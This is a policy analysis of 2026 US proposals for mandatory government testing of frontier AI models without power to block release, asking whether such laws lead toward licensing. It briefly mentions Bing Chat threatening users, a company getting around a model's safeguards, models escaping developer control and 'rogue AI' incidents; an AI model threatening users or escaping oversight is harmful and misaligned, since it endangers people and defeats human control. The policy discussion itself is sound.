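# Mandatory AI testing without power to block release: a step toward licensing or a substitute for it

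## What testing without a veto means and where the law stands

Governments worried about dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) can try to examine frontier models before the public gets them. These are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a small number of companies build them. A tester might want to know whether a new model can break into a power company's network or give real help to someone designing a biological weapon. In the United States, the civilian body for this work is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce. Some proposals would also involve the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence agency.

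Several American proposals from 2026 would require developers to submit their models for government testing but let the developers decide whether to release them. Such a law is an access-only mandate. It includes no veto, meaning a legal power to delay, refuse or reverse a release. Under licensing, by contrast, nobody may release a model until an authority approves it.

People who want licensing disagree about whether to accept an access-only law in the meantime. This weaker law may be a stepping stone that makes a stronger one more likely, because it trains testers, produces evidence and gets companies used to inspection. Or it may be a substitute that satisfies the demand for action and then stays as it is. Opponents of licensing face the same question, since they would want to avoid a stepping stone.

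### From voluntary testing to licensing

The available arrangements differ in who decides on the release and in the default on silence, which is what happens under the law if the authority has not acted by its deadline.

| Arrangement | Who decides on release | If the authority has not acted |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary access | The developer, which also chooses whether to allow a test | Release goes ahead |
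| Compelled access | The developer, after handing over the model | Release goes ahead; there is no set wait |
| Compelled access with a waiting period | The developer, after a fixed number of days | Release goes ahead when the days run out |
| Emergency stop power | The developer, unless an authority or court steps in | Release goes ahead |
| Approval before release (licensing) | The authority, or an auditor applying its standards | The model stays off the market |

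The right-hand column changes only in the last row. Under a stop power, officials must find the danger, document it and act in time, so in practice products are released when the tester is understaffed. Under approval, the same understaffing keeps products off the market, which gives developers a reason to lobby for a better-funded tester. But the drafting can make the two similar: an approval law that treats an unanswered application as granted after 60 days works much like a waiting period with a stop power attached.

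A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make release conditional on taking part in federal testing, with daily fines for developers that do not, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Because developers would not have to pass the test, the bill stops short of licensing. A draft from Senate negotiators goes further. It combines a duty of care for AI companies with a federal power to block unsafe models, and would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

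Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, set out something close to licensing in October. The committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) describes a system in which federal experts write safety standards and developers cannot release a covered model until an independent audit confirms that it meets them.

### The voluntary order and the access-only proposals

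The current federal arrangement is voluntary. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, issued in early June 2026, invites developers to submit their most capable models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before a planned release, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). In August, five Democratic senators criticized how the administration was running the scheme. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office, cites "haphazard" responses to models from Anthropic and OpenAI and opaque standards for judging national security risk. If the complaint is fair, a voluntary scheme can still affect particular releases, but without published rules.

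At about the same time, OpenAI published its own plan for a federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). It would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation of their capabilities, safeguards and remaining risk before public release. CAISI could recommend changes, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a statutory deadline for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

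Two conditions in the blueprint matter as much as the missing veto. The testing requirement would begin only once CAISI has "sufficient technical expertise and operational capacity", and OpenAI does not say who would decide when it does. The plan would also displace state laws on the same frontier risks. But OpenAI also proposes barring federal agencies from using frontier systems that have had no recognized safety evaluation, which would give companies that want government customers a reason to have their systems evaluated.

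In July, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026) in the U.S. Senate as S.5061. The bill would require developers to give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release, including the software needed to run it and its weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run a copy. Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026) presented the bill as mandatory government testing, though what it makes mandatory is the handover. It sets the NSA no deadline for finishing a test.

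S.5061 defines a frontier model by what it can do and sets no threshold for computing power. The definition covers any model that performs at a high level, or that someone could modify to do so, on tasks that seriously endanger national security, national economic security, or public health or safety. A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, would work out how to measure that performance but would have no authority over individual releases. Its members would include officials from the NSA and the Treasury as well as outside experts, some of them from AI companies.

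The developer gets back guidance, which the bill calls voluntary. It covers threats to the model's security and the model's use by foreign actors to hack critical infrastructure, develop weapons or conduct surveillance. This list is narrower than the definition of a frontier model suggests. For example, a model that escapes its developer's control does not clearly fall under any of these headings.

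A developer that fails to give access on time faces a fine of at least $100,000 a day, with no stated maximum, but there is no penalty for ignoring the guidance. Before suing, the Attorney General must give the developer seven days to correct the failure by withdrawing the model from the market and handing it to the NSA.

Warner's second bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, would create an AI Safety Board and require access 45 days before release. This amounts to at least compelled access with a waiting period, and the wait is more than twice as long as in S.5061. On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass the second bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected, according to Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*.

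### One model under S.5061, day by day

Suppose S.5061 is in force and a company has finished a new model. The company first has to judge whether the bill covers the model. It decides that the bill does, and enters the model in a NIST registry, as the bill requires before release.

The company must give the NSA the model's weights and supporting software at least 21 days before release. NSA staff then probe the model in a secure test-bed over the following weeks. Operators of critical infrastructure can also use the test-bed to see what the model could do to systems like theirs. This may be the most practical part of the bill, because it lets defenders examine a new tool before attackers have it.

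On day 20, testing shows that the model can, without human help, take over control software that many water utilities use. The NSA tells the company and advises it not to release the model until the utilities have fixed the flaw in the software.

On day 21 the company may release the model anyway. It may also wait a month, or add a filter and release that afternoon. S.5061 treats all of these choices alike. King & Spalding point out that there is no procedure for resolving the dispute if the company thinks the test was flawed. The bill's section on testing also doesn't require the NSA or the company to publish the result, so customers might never hear of it. The test does give the government information it would not otherwise have. The government can warn the utilities and press the company in private, but any power to stop the release would have to come from another law.

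If testing takes longer, say 35 days, the company can lawfully release the model on day 21, two weeks before the warning arrives. If the company has published the weights for anyone to download, no one can recall the copies.

Now suppose the company refuses access and releases the model on day 0. The NIST director reports the violation to the Attorney General, who gives notice, and the company has a week to withdraw the model and hand it over. If it does neither, the fine comes to at least $36.5 million over a year. Oddly, the daily charge applies to each day the model is on the market without the NSA's "voluntary" guidance, so a company that broke the access rule could keep owing money until the NSA issued that guidance. A company that gave access on time owes nothing, even if the guidance never comes.

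So S.5061 requires a model to be taken off the market if the NSA did not have access to it for 21 days, even if the model would have passed its test. Once the NSA has had that access, the model may go on sale even if it fails badly.

OpenAI's blueprint would change day 21 only by requiring the company to tell the public what the testers found and what it did about it. The company could still go ahead with the release. The disclosure could be a strong deterrent for a company with customers and insurers, but a weaker one when the finding is too sensitive to publish in full, such as a working attack on water utilities.

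### The law in December 2026 and the new Congress

No federal statute requires developers to let the government test a frontier model before release. Only three states, California, New York and Illinois, have frontier-model laws. These laws cover transparency, company safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). They require companies to describe and document their own precautions, but they do not require a model to pass a government test before release.

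The access-only bills have not come close to passing. The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker entry, *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026), shows no co-sponsors for S.5061 and no action after its introduction on 21 July. Cruz was also negotiating a bipartisan safety bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that those talks had reached a standstill by late September, and Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait for the session after the election. Bills lapse if they have not passed when a Congress ends in January, and their sponsors must start again.

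They will start again in a different Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November, which will give them the committee chairs and subpoena power (Bracy, 2026, *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*). In the boldest forecast, made the morning after the vote, Hashim (2026, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*) expects a law requiring testing *and approval* of the most powerful models within the first few months of 2027. That would be stronger than the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill on federal oversight of frontier AI. If Hashim is right, Congress may skip the access-only stage.

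Hashim's early count gave Democrats perhaps 56 Senate seats and at most 261 in the House. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so four Republicans would have to join. President Trump can also veto a bill, as Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, which on the same count means 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, is more guarded than Hashim, arguing that the new Congress could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but will not end the patchwork of state laws. A president who opposes requiring approval before release might still accept testing, in which case lawmakers would face a choice early in 2027 between a weak law and no law.

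### Will a weak law grow stronger, and should it?

Much of the debate over access-only laws mixes predictions about whether Congress will later upgrade such a law to licensing with opinions about whether it should.

Someone who answers yes to both will back testing now as the first step. Someone who wants licensing but expects the weak law to remain in place has reason to hold out for more. A September 2026 coalition letter to the Senate leans this way. It was published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation with Public Citizen, Consumer Reports and others (ARI, 2026). The signatories describe binding government standards as the minimum for any federal law and warn senators against giving up strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal ones. They do not demand licensing by name, but S.5061 alone would not satisfy them.

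Opponents of licensing draw the opposite conclusion from the same prediction. If an access-only law is likely to stay as it is, they can welcome it, because the government learns what it needs to know and companies keep control of their products. OpenAI's blueprint is near this position but does not fully match it, since it would let CAISI take on new responsibilities as risks become clearer. If the law is likely to grow, they should oppose it from the start. Two people who agree about whether the law will grow can therefore vote on opposite sides, and an advocate of licensing can vote against the same bill as someone who wants no regulation at all.

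For those who do want licensing, a simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates the choice between accepting an access-only law and holding out for licensing. Let a licensing law be worth 1, no law 0, and an access-only law *w*, somewhere in between. Let *q* be the chance that Congress later upgrades the access-only law to licensing, and *p* the chance of winning licensing by holding out. If holding out fails, there is no law.

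Taking the weak law first gives 1 with probability *q* and *w* otherwise, an expected value of *q* + (1 − *q*)*w*, which is the same as *w* + *q*(1 − *w*). Holding out has an expected value of *p*. Taking the weak law first is therefore better when

*w* + *q*(1 − *w*) > *p*

With *w* = 0.2 and *q* = 0.25, the left side is 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.4, so an advocate of licensing should hold out for it only if the chance of getting it that way is above 40 percent. With no chance of a later upgrade, *q* is zero and the threshold falls to 20 percent.

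The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The calculation counts the upgrade in full however late it comes. If licensing that arrives years later is worth only 0.5, the left side falls to 0.275. Separately, *w* could be negative, because a weak federal law that wipes out stronger state laws could leave the public worse off than no federal law. If *w* is −0.1, the left side is 0.175.

The case for settling early depends most on the assumption that holding out for licensing risks ending with nothing. If the same weak law, with the same chance of an upgrade, would still be available after a failed attempt at licensing, the only downside of trying for licensing first is the delay, and there is little reason to settle early. Advocates of the weak law need to show that the chance to pass it won't last.

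Each of the three quantities depends on facts that people can investigate. *w* depends on whether testers find dangers that companies then fix, whether a government test leads the public to trust a release too much, and what happens to state law. The best guides to *q* are the history of older notification laws for drugs, chemicals, medical devices, supplements and cosmetics, the record of AI testing bodies in keeping their staff and authority, and the progress of test science towards a standard that a model could pass or fail. Congress can raise *q* directly by writing a trigger for stronger powers into the first law. *p* depends on the votes in the new Congress, on the president, and on whether states remain free to pass strong laws while the advocates of licensing wait.

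## The case for testing first and licensing later

The bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal comes closest, of those in Congress, to making testing a formal first step towards licensing. It would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy within 90 days of enactment. Within 360 days, the energy secretary would have to use the test results to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, covering certification and licensing, and then update it every year. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, Biometric Update reports. The first plan would be based on about nine months of testing at most, and Congress would not have to act on it.

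The case for testing AI first and licensing it later combines four claims. People who favor testing first rarely make all four, and any one could be true while the others are false.

One argument for testing first is that it trains the staff a licensing office would need. Testers have to know how to get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, and how to tell a real ability from a lucky answer. They learn this by working on real models under deadlines. A licensing office full of beginners would have to approve models without properly checking them or delay all of them.

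Testing also leaves a record of what each model could do, which safeguards held and how the developer responded to warnings. Legislators could later use this record to decide which models need a license and what a license should require.

Testing also makes government review a normal part of a release. Companies that hand over every new model will plan their launches around the test and hire people to deal with the testers, so adding a veto later changes one step in a procedure that everyone already follows. But the newsletter writer carvao, in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*, wants American reviews to stick to clearly defined, high-risk capabilities, because otherwise a safety review "can drift into a licensing regime".

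The last claim is about timing: an access-only law can pass now, and a licensing law cannot.

### The evidence dilemma

Much of the appeal of testing comes from what the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) calls the evidence dilemma. Governments that act on thin evidence may impose rules that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for better evidence, they may be unprepared when the harm comes or no longer able to prevent it. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, chaired the report's 96 expert contributors, who included a panel nominated by 30 governments and several international bodies.

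Sudden improvements make waiting more dangerous. If models get better at a steady pace, this year's tests give a fair idea of what next year's models will do, and a government has some time between the first worrying result and the first serious harm. After a jump, evidence of a danger can arrive at the same time as the danger itself. Bengio had an example by the time the report appeared in January. The experts had stopped writing on 5 December 2024, and OpenAI had since shared early results from a model called o3, which did much better than any earlier model on several hard tests of programming and scientific reasoning. It also achieved a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that Bengio had until recently thought out of reach.

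The next edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), describes a slightly different drawback of acting early, which is that it can entrench ineffective measures. It adds that the pace of development makes it harder for institutions to build the capacity to govern AI. A government that waits may therefore have more catching up to do.

Requiring developers to give testers access to their models looks like a solution because a mistake would do little harm. If frontier models turn out to be harmless, a testing law will have required some paperwork and perhaps three weeks per model. A mistaken veto could keep a useful model off the market for much longer. The tests would also produce evidence about whether a veto was necessary.

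The risk of entrenchment also complicates this argument, because an access-only law could itself prove ineffective and still stay in place. OpenAI proposes overriding state laws at the same time, which would be a large commitment based on little evidence.

Testing first could shorten the wait for a working licensing system. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Congress needs 12 months to pass a licensing law once worrying evidence appears, and a new authority needs another 18 months to hire staff and learn the work. Starting from nothing, the wait is 30 months. If an earlier testing law has already put experienced staff in place, it is 12 months.

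Now suppose a dangerous ability takes 15 months to spread from the first model that has it to models that anyone can download. The country that tested first is ready in time, and the other is 15 months late. But if a jump in capabilities cuts those 15 months to three, both are too late. The country that tested first already has a regulator, but it still needs time to pass a law. A government could respond to a sudden jump in time only if it already had the power to stop releases.

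### How much evidence is enough?

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a safety bill for frontier models, and insisted that regulation be based on empirical evidence and science. That year, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 co-authors argued that highly committal rules should require a high standard of evidence for the risks.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that requiring too much evidence before regulating can be self-defeating, because much of that evidence never appears without regulation. For example, after Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, since the documents may turn up in court. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed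 regulation for years by calling for more research.

Casper and colleagues propose holding different kinds of rules to different standards. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, while process regulation limits how they go about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, and a requirement for nutrition labels is process. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not always a decisive one, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules.

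By these definitions, an access-only mandate is a process rule and a veto is a substantive one, so the argument supports testing now and deciding about vetoes later. It gives less support to the current bills. Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for regulation, including government institutes that evaluate systems, a duty to register models and a duty to commission independent risk assessments, but they do not include a duty to give models to a government tester. They also want developers' documentation to be public, with redactions, whereas S.5061 would not require anyone to publish the test results.

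By June 2025 the two sides had moved close together, with both supporting rules that produce evidence. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom had requested in the month of the veto, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommend "evidence-generating policy", such as public disclosure, access for outside researchers and a system for reporting harmful incidents. They take no position on particular bills, but they reject the idea that governments must wait for harm, pointing out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict what it would do. The move from testing to licensing depends on how strong the evidence must be before a government can stop a product, and the two sides may still disagree about that.

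Bommasani and colleagues also argue for acting quickly, citing the early internet. Computer scientists were warning about its weak security by the 1970s. In 1988 a graduate student released the Morris worm, a program that compromised 5 to 10 percent of all connected machines within a day. The authorities prosecuted the student but did not address the underlying weaknesses, which were still there when the internet became a commercial network and were by then harder to fix.

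A less encouraging example in the same report is the first federal rule on cigarettes, which in 1966 required one mild line of warning on each pack. Tobacco companies had lobbied for that wording, and Bommasani and colleagues argue that a stronger warning would have changed more people's smoking habits. An early law may be easy to pass because the industry has helped weaken it.

Casper and colleagues also answer the objection that process rules are a slippery slope. They agree that the information these rules produce could lead to stricter laws, but only if it persuades policymakers to pass them. Carvao fears the same sequence but with habit as its cause, which could bring licensing even if the tests find little. On Casper and colleagues' account, the tests would have to find something serious and legislators would have to hear about it.

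### Building the tester before the veto

The idea that a licensing authority needs preparation predates the current bills. *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a licensing system for frontier AI that borrows from how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. It names three urgent tasks for making such a system work in future: researchers, companies and agencies should improve their evaluation methods, policymakers should start to specify what a model must show before release, and researchers should find better ways to track the use of computing power.

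A short test before release would prepare staff for only part of that work. In the *Certified Safe* design, the regulator authorizes a model's training before it begins, writes a list of requirements during training and then checks the developer's experiments against the list. NSA staff with 21 days to probe a finished model would get good at finding dangerous abilities, but they would get little practice writing requirements and none defending a refusal against a company's lawyers. *Certified Safe* also suggests considering an approval step in any system of regulation, because such a step promotes transparency and compliance. If so, leaving out the veto may make the testers' work harder and slow their learning.

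OpenAI's blueprint is a detailed example of building an institution in stages. Congress would first make CAISI permanent, let it hire quickly at competitive salaries and give it access to classified computers for its evaluations. Mandatory evaluation would come next. Outside firms certified by CAISI would also assess the largest developers periodically, focusing at first on how much AI is speeding up its own development. CAISI would take on new duties gradually, with the staff and money to carry them out. OpenAI does not present a veto as the next stage, and prefers several sources of expertise to "a single institutional gatekeeper".

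This sequence reverses the first of the four claims. Advocates of the stepping-stone view expect mandatory testing to produce skilled testers, but OpenAI wants skilled testers in place before testing becomes mandatory. If CAISI can become competent through voluntary work and better funding, it does not need an access-only law to get there. If it can't, OpenAI's condition could postpone the mandate indefinitely.

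Testing expertise may also build up in the wrong agency. S.5061 would train testers at the NSA, and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would train them at the Department of Energy. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that three recent proposals with a power to block models would all put the regulator in the Commerce Department. Staff can move between agencies, but Congress would have to plan for it.

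### What compulsion would add

Government testers already get access to some models without a mandate. OpenAI notes that frontier developers have worked with CAISI on evaluations before release, and with its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute. A law that only requires access is worth fighting for only if it adds to this voluntary access.

A testing mandate would probably add little to staff training, which depends more on money than on legal powers. A bill that Republican Senator Todd Young introduced earlier in 2026 would write CAISI into law and have it develop voluntary testing standards (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). CAISI's staff could build a good deal of skill through voluntary testing. A mandate would help, however, if a company withheld the model that testers most needed to practice on.

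Mandatory testing matters far more for the record of what models can do. If ten models reach the market and companies volunteer only the eight that worry them least, the record will make frontier AI look safer than it is, however skilled the testers are. Companies can also leave a voluntary scheme after an embarrassing result. A mandate with large fines would solve most of this problem, as long as it covers the right models.

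A statute would also make review a more stable habit, because it would bind every developer and outlast the current administration. But informal pressure from the executive branch may already have got companies used to more than an access-only law would require. Hashim and colleagues describe one of the new bills, which would require approval before release, as in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach. They also report that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

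Events in early December 2026 have weakened the remaining claim, that only a testing law can pass now. All three new proposals would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, is a full licensing bill.
- The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The Republican who co-led the original version has not formally joined this one.
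- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican in the House, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make models meet government safety standards.

None of these has passed, but neither has any access-only bill. Republicans have sponsored Young's voluntary standards, Hawley's mandatory testing and the SAFE AI Act's blocking power, so their support does not obviously decline as the bills get stronger. Sponsorship is a poor guide to whether a bill can get 60 votes in the Senate. A weak bill may still be the only one that can, but its advocates have not yet shown this.

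The SAFE AI Act would also reverse the usual order. The commerce secretary could almost immediately begin issuing emergency orders to halt a model, while most of the other measures would take 18 months to come into force. Hashim and colleagues consider that delay the draft's biggest problem. Still, a government would need the power to halt a model if capabilities jumped suddenly, and the act would provide it while the testers were still learning.

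Maria Cantwell's change of position is evidence on the same point, because the influential senator moved towards licensing without a weak law as a first step. Earlier in 2026 she co-sponsored Young's bill on voluntary standards. By October she was proposing the near-licensing framework, which also calls for continuous testing by the government and outside groups. No federal testing mandate took effect in between. Roll Call reported the change alongside a sharp rise in safety concerns within the industry.

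### What would make "later" arrive

Advocates of testing first seldom specify which results should lead Congress to add a power to block releases. This omission matters because almost any result can also be used to argue for waiting.

| What happens under the testing law | The case for adding a veto | The case for leaving the law alone |
|---|---|---|
| Testers find few dangers | Future models may be worse | Current models are safe enough |
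| Testers find dangers and companies fix them | The next company may refuse | Advice works without a veto |
| Testers find a danger and a company releases the model anyway | Advice has failed | The test may have been wrong, or no harm followed |
| Testers miss a danger and people get hurt | Society needs stronger protection | Tests this poor should not decide releases |

A company that ignores a serious warning gives advocates of licensing their best argument, but only if people outside the agency find out. OpenAI's plan would ensure this through publication, but S.5061 would not. Without publication, a testing law could produce excellent testers but do little to persuade Congress to require licensing.

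Supporters could make their prediction easier to check by naming in advance the results they expect. For the claim about staff, they might predict that the tester will finish nine out of ten evaluations before the deadline for two years running. For the claim about the record, they might predict a published list of every serious warning and what the developer did about it. It would count against the stepping-stone view if such results did not appear by an agreed date, or if they appeared without any move in Congress towards a veto. Bengio describes safety frameworks that already work in a similar way, in which new evidence of a risk triggers specific safeguards. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would guarantee that Congress received a plan each year, but it specifies no test result that would oblige Congress to vote on one.

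## The case that testing will take the place of licensing

People who support mandatory testing as a first step toward licensing assume that Congress will return to the subject once it has the test results. Those who see a testing law without power to block release as a substitute for licensing doubt that Congress will.

People who expect testing to replace licensing argue that attention to AI risk comes in short periods, usually after an alarming new model or an accident, and that legislators pass difficult laws only while it lasts. Passing a law that requires testing but can't block releases uses up one of these periods. Its sponsors claim a victory, committee staff move on, and legislators who are asked about AI can point to the statute. Meanwhile, companies set launch dates on the assumption that no test can stop a release, and they promise customers products on those dates. Power to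 block releases would threaten those plans, so companies defend the existing law as a sensible system that works. When attention returns, legislators can say that the matter is settled or that the law needs more time.

Political scientists call this kind of effect policy feedback, meaning that a law changes the politics of later laws. People who see testing as a step toward licensing also rely on policy feedback, but they expect it to make companies object less to a veto.

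A weak law can also lose its effect if no one amends it as circumstances change, a process called institutional drift. Three weeks may be long enough to test a 2026 model but far too short to test a 2028 model that can work on its own for months. Companies that like the law as it is would only have to block amendments, which is easier in Congress than passing them.

### Asking for a veto now

Lawmakers could avoid this trap by including the power to block releases in the first law. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked for such a power in a June 2026 essay. He wanted mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*. He compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, and argued that releases of models that fall short of high safety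 standards should be "blocked or reversed".

Anthropic published a detailed proposal, the Advanced AI Framework, at the same time. According to the summary in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the rules would apply to models that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, from companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. These companies would have to test their models, publish summaries of the results and hire at least one qualified independent evaluator to publish a review. The government could block or deter the deployment of a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

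This is an emergency stop power, not licensing. Under the framework, policymakers could also begin with a "lighter-touch approach" and adapt it as models become more capable and evaluators more experienced.

The government could already stop a model without a testing law. On 12 June it issued an export control directive against Anthropic's Fable 5 that effectively suspended access to the model worldwide. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein describes the directive as standardless, and quotes the essay in which Amodei had asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

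In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) uses the same episode to argue for mandatory vetting. The directive came after another company found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and reported it to officials who had taken no part in earlier safety evaluations. The administration later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had made the model safe.

Under Sexton's proposal, someone would have to decide before each frontier release whether the model was safe, and a model that failed could not go on sale. CAISI or government-licensed private auditors could make that decision. Sexton wants decisions to be time-bound and as reversible as possible, so that a block does not become a permanent ban through inaction. But reversing a block is much easier than reversing the release of a downloadable model.

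Sexton denies that the aim is to give the government a standing veto, arguing that it already has one in practice. The memo does propose a veto in the ordinary sense, but one with published reasons and a regular procedure. It criticizes the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would let the commerce secretary suspend a model in an emergency, for not requiring anyone to decide before release whether to block it. Sexton also wants CAISI's budget to rise from $15 million to at least $100 million a year.

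### The leaked Anthropic bill

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The debate that followed is the fullest recent one over whether a weak AI law would prevent a strong one. The draft goes further than an access-only mandate because it includes a power to stop a model. Its critics say officials would find that power very hard to use and the law would be very hard to strengthen.

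Outside evaluators would check the developers' models, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. To suspend the model, Commerce would have to convince a federal court that there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control.

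Suppose an evaluator finds that a new model can take over control software at many water utilities. Commerce's lawyers may be able to show that contaminated water could kill hundreds of people, but they may still lose if they cannot show that an attack is imminent. An attack likely to injure 40 people and cause $900 million in damage would fall below both thresholds, however certain it was.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that evaluators would certify themselves, with no license or standards required. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, expects auditors to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Firms that made their living from cheap audits would also have a reason to oppose stricter ones later.

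In court, Commerce would have to make a detailed case separate from the evaluator's findings. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator, and would have to consider the harm that a blocking order might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objects that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model on the market. He also thinks the draft would probably make it harder than it is now to get a court order against a model, because it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risks.

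The draft's rigidity is the most important feature for the substitute argument. Under the draft, Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. Because the draft would also override state frontier laws, any stronger rule would need a new act of Congress. Hashim warns that the bill could close a policy window that now seems wide open. Anthropic's June framework had suggested starting lightly and adapting later, but the draft kept only the light start and gave the regulator no way to adapt.

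Hashim credits the draft with improving on the FRONTIER Act in areas including company security, containment failures and automated AI research. But Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced that act in July, before a summer of incidents with rogue AI systems raised public concern, and Hashim argues that bills written afterwards should be stronger.

A weak bill can also do damage before it becomes law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objects to Anthropic offering its draft bill as "a template or anchor". If a company known for its concern about safety starts by proposing modest terms, other negotiators may treat anything tougher as extreme.

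### Anthropic's replies

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied within days. Cimino said the draft put the framework's ideas into legislative language for a few congressional offices and left out some things the company wanted in a law. Cimino thought the power to halt a model needs protection against abuse, so courts should apply a meaningful standard, but not one so high that nobody ever uses the power. The harm thresholds came from California law, and Cimino accepted that it was probably time to reconsider them. Anthropic would also rewrite the wording on state laws.

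Cimino compares the court procedure to the one for urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz answers that workplace safety officials can get a temporary court order without notice, which stops the danger while the dispute continues. Mowshowitz wants officials to be able to take down a model first and defend the decision in court soon afterwards, because some AI accidents may be impossible to undo.

The two sides also differ over how much existing power the draft would remove. Stanciuc reports that no other agency or official could suspend a model. Cimino says the government would keep its other national security powers and export controls. If Cimino is right, officials could still do to another model what they did to Fable 5.

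Amodei gave a different defense in early December, after Bullock wrote that people should now judge Anthropic by its actions on legislation. According to 凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), a Chinese news report, Amodei said that the leaked text was not a complete bill or even a first draft. He took responsibility for letting it look like a finished bill and for wording the override of state laws too broadly. He said he had not read the text, because it was not a serious attempt to pass a law. In a real campaign, he said, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks talking to members of Congress.

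This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's first statement. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the bill "represents the proposals" in the framework and calling them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Whatever Amodei intended, congressional offices had good reason to read the draft as terms that Anthropic would accept.

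### Was a stronger law within reach?

A weak law can displace a strong one only if the strong one had a real chance of passing and the weak one reduced it. In the earlier notation, substitution means that *q*, the chance of a later upgrade, is lower than *p*, the chance of winning licensing by holding out. The weak law may still be worth passing. In the earlier example, with *q* at 0.25, it had an expected value of 0.4, so it would be better than holding out if *p* were 0.35, even though passing it would cut the chance of licensing by ten percentage points. Someone who opposes a testing law for this reason has to show that the loss is large or that testing without a veto is worth little.

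A stronger bill that had passed one chamber would be good evidence that a stronger law had a real chance, as would a count of committed votes along with a president willing to sign. Evidence that a weak law reduced that chance could include sponsors who dropped a stronger bill after the weak one passed, or opponents who cited the existing law as their reason for voting no. Comparing similar states with and without a weak law would also help.

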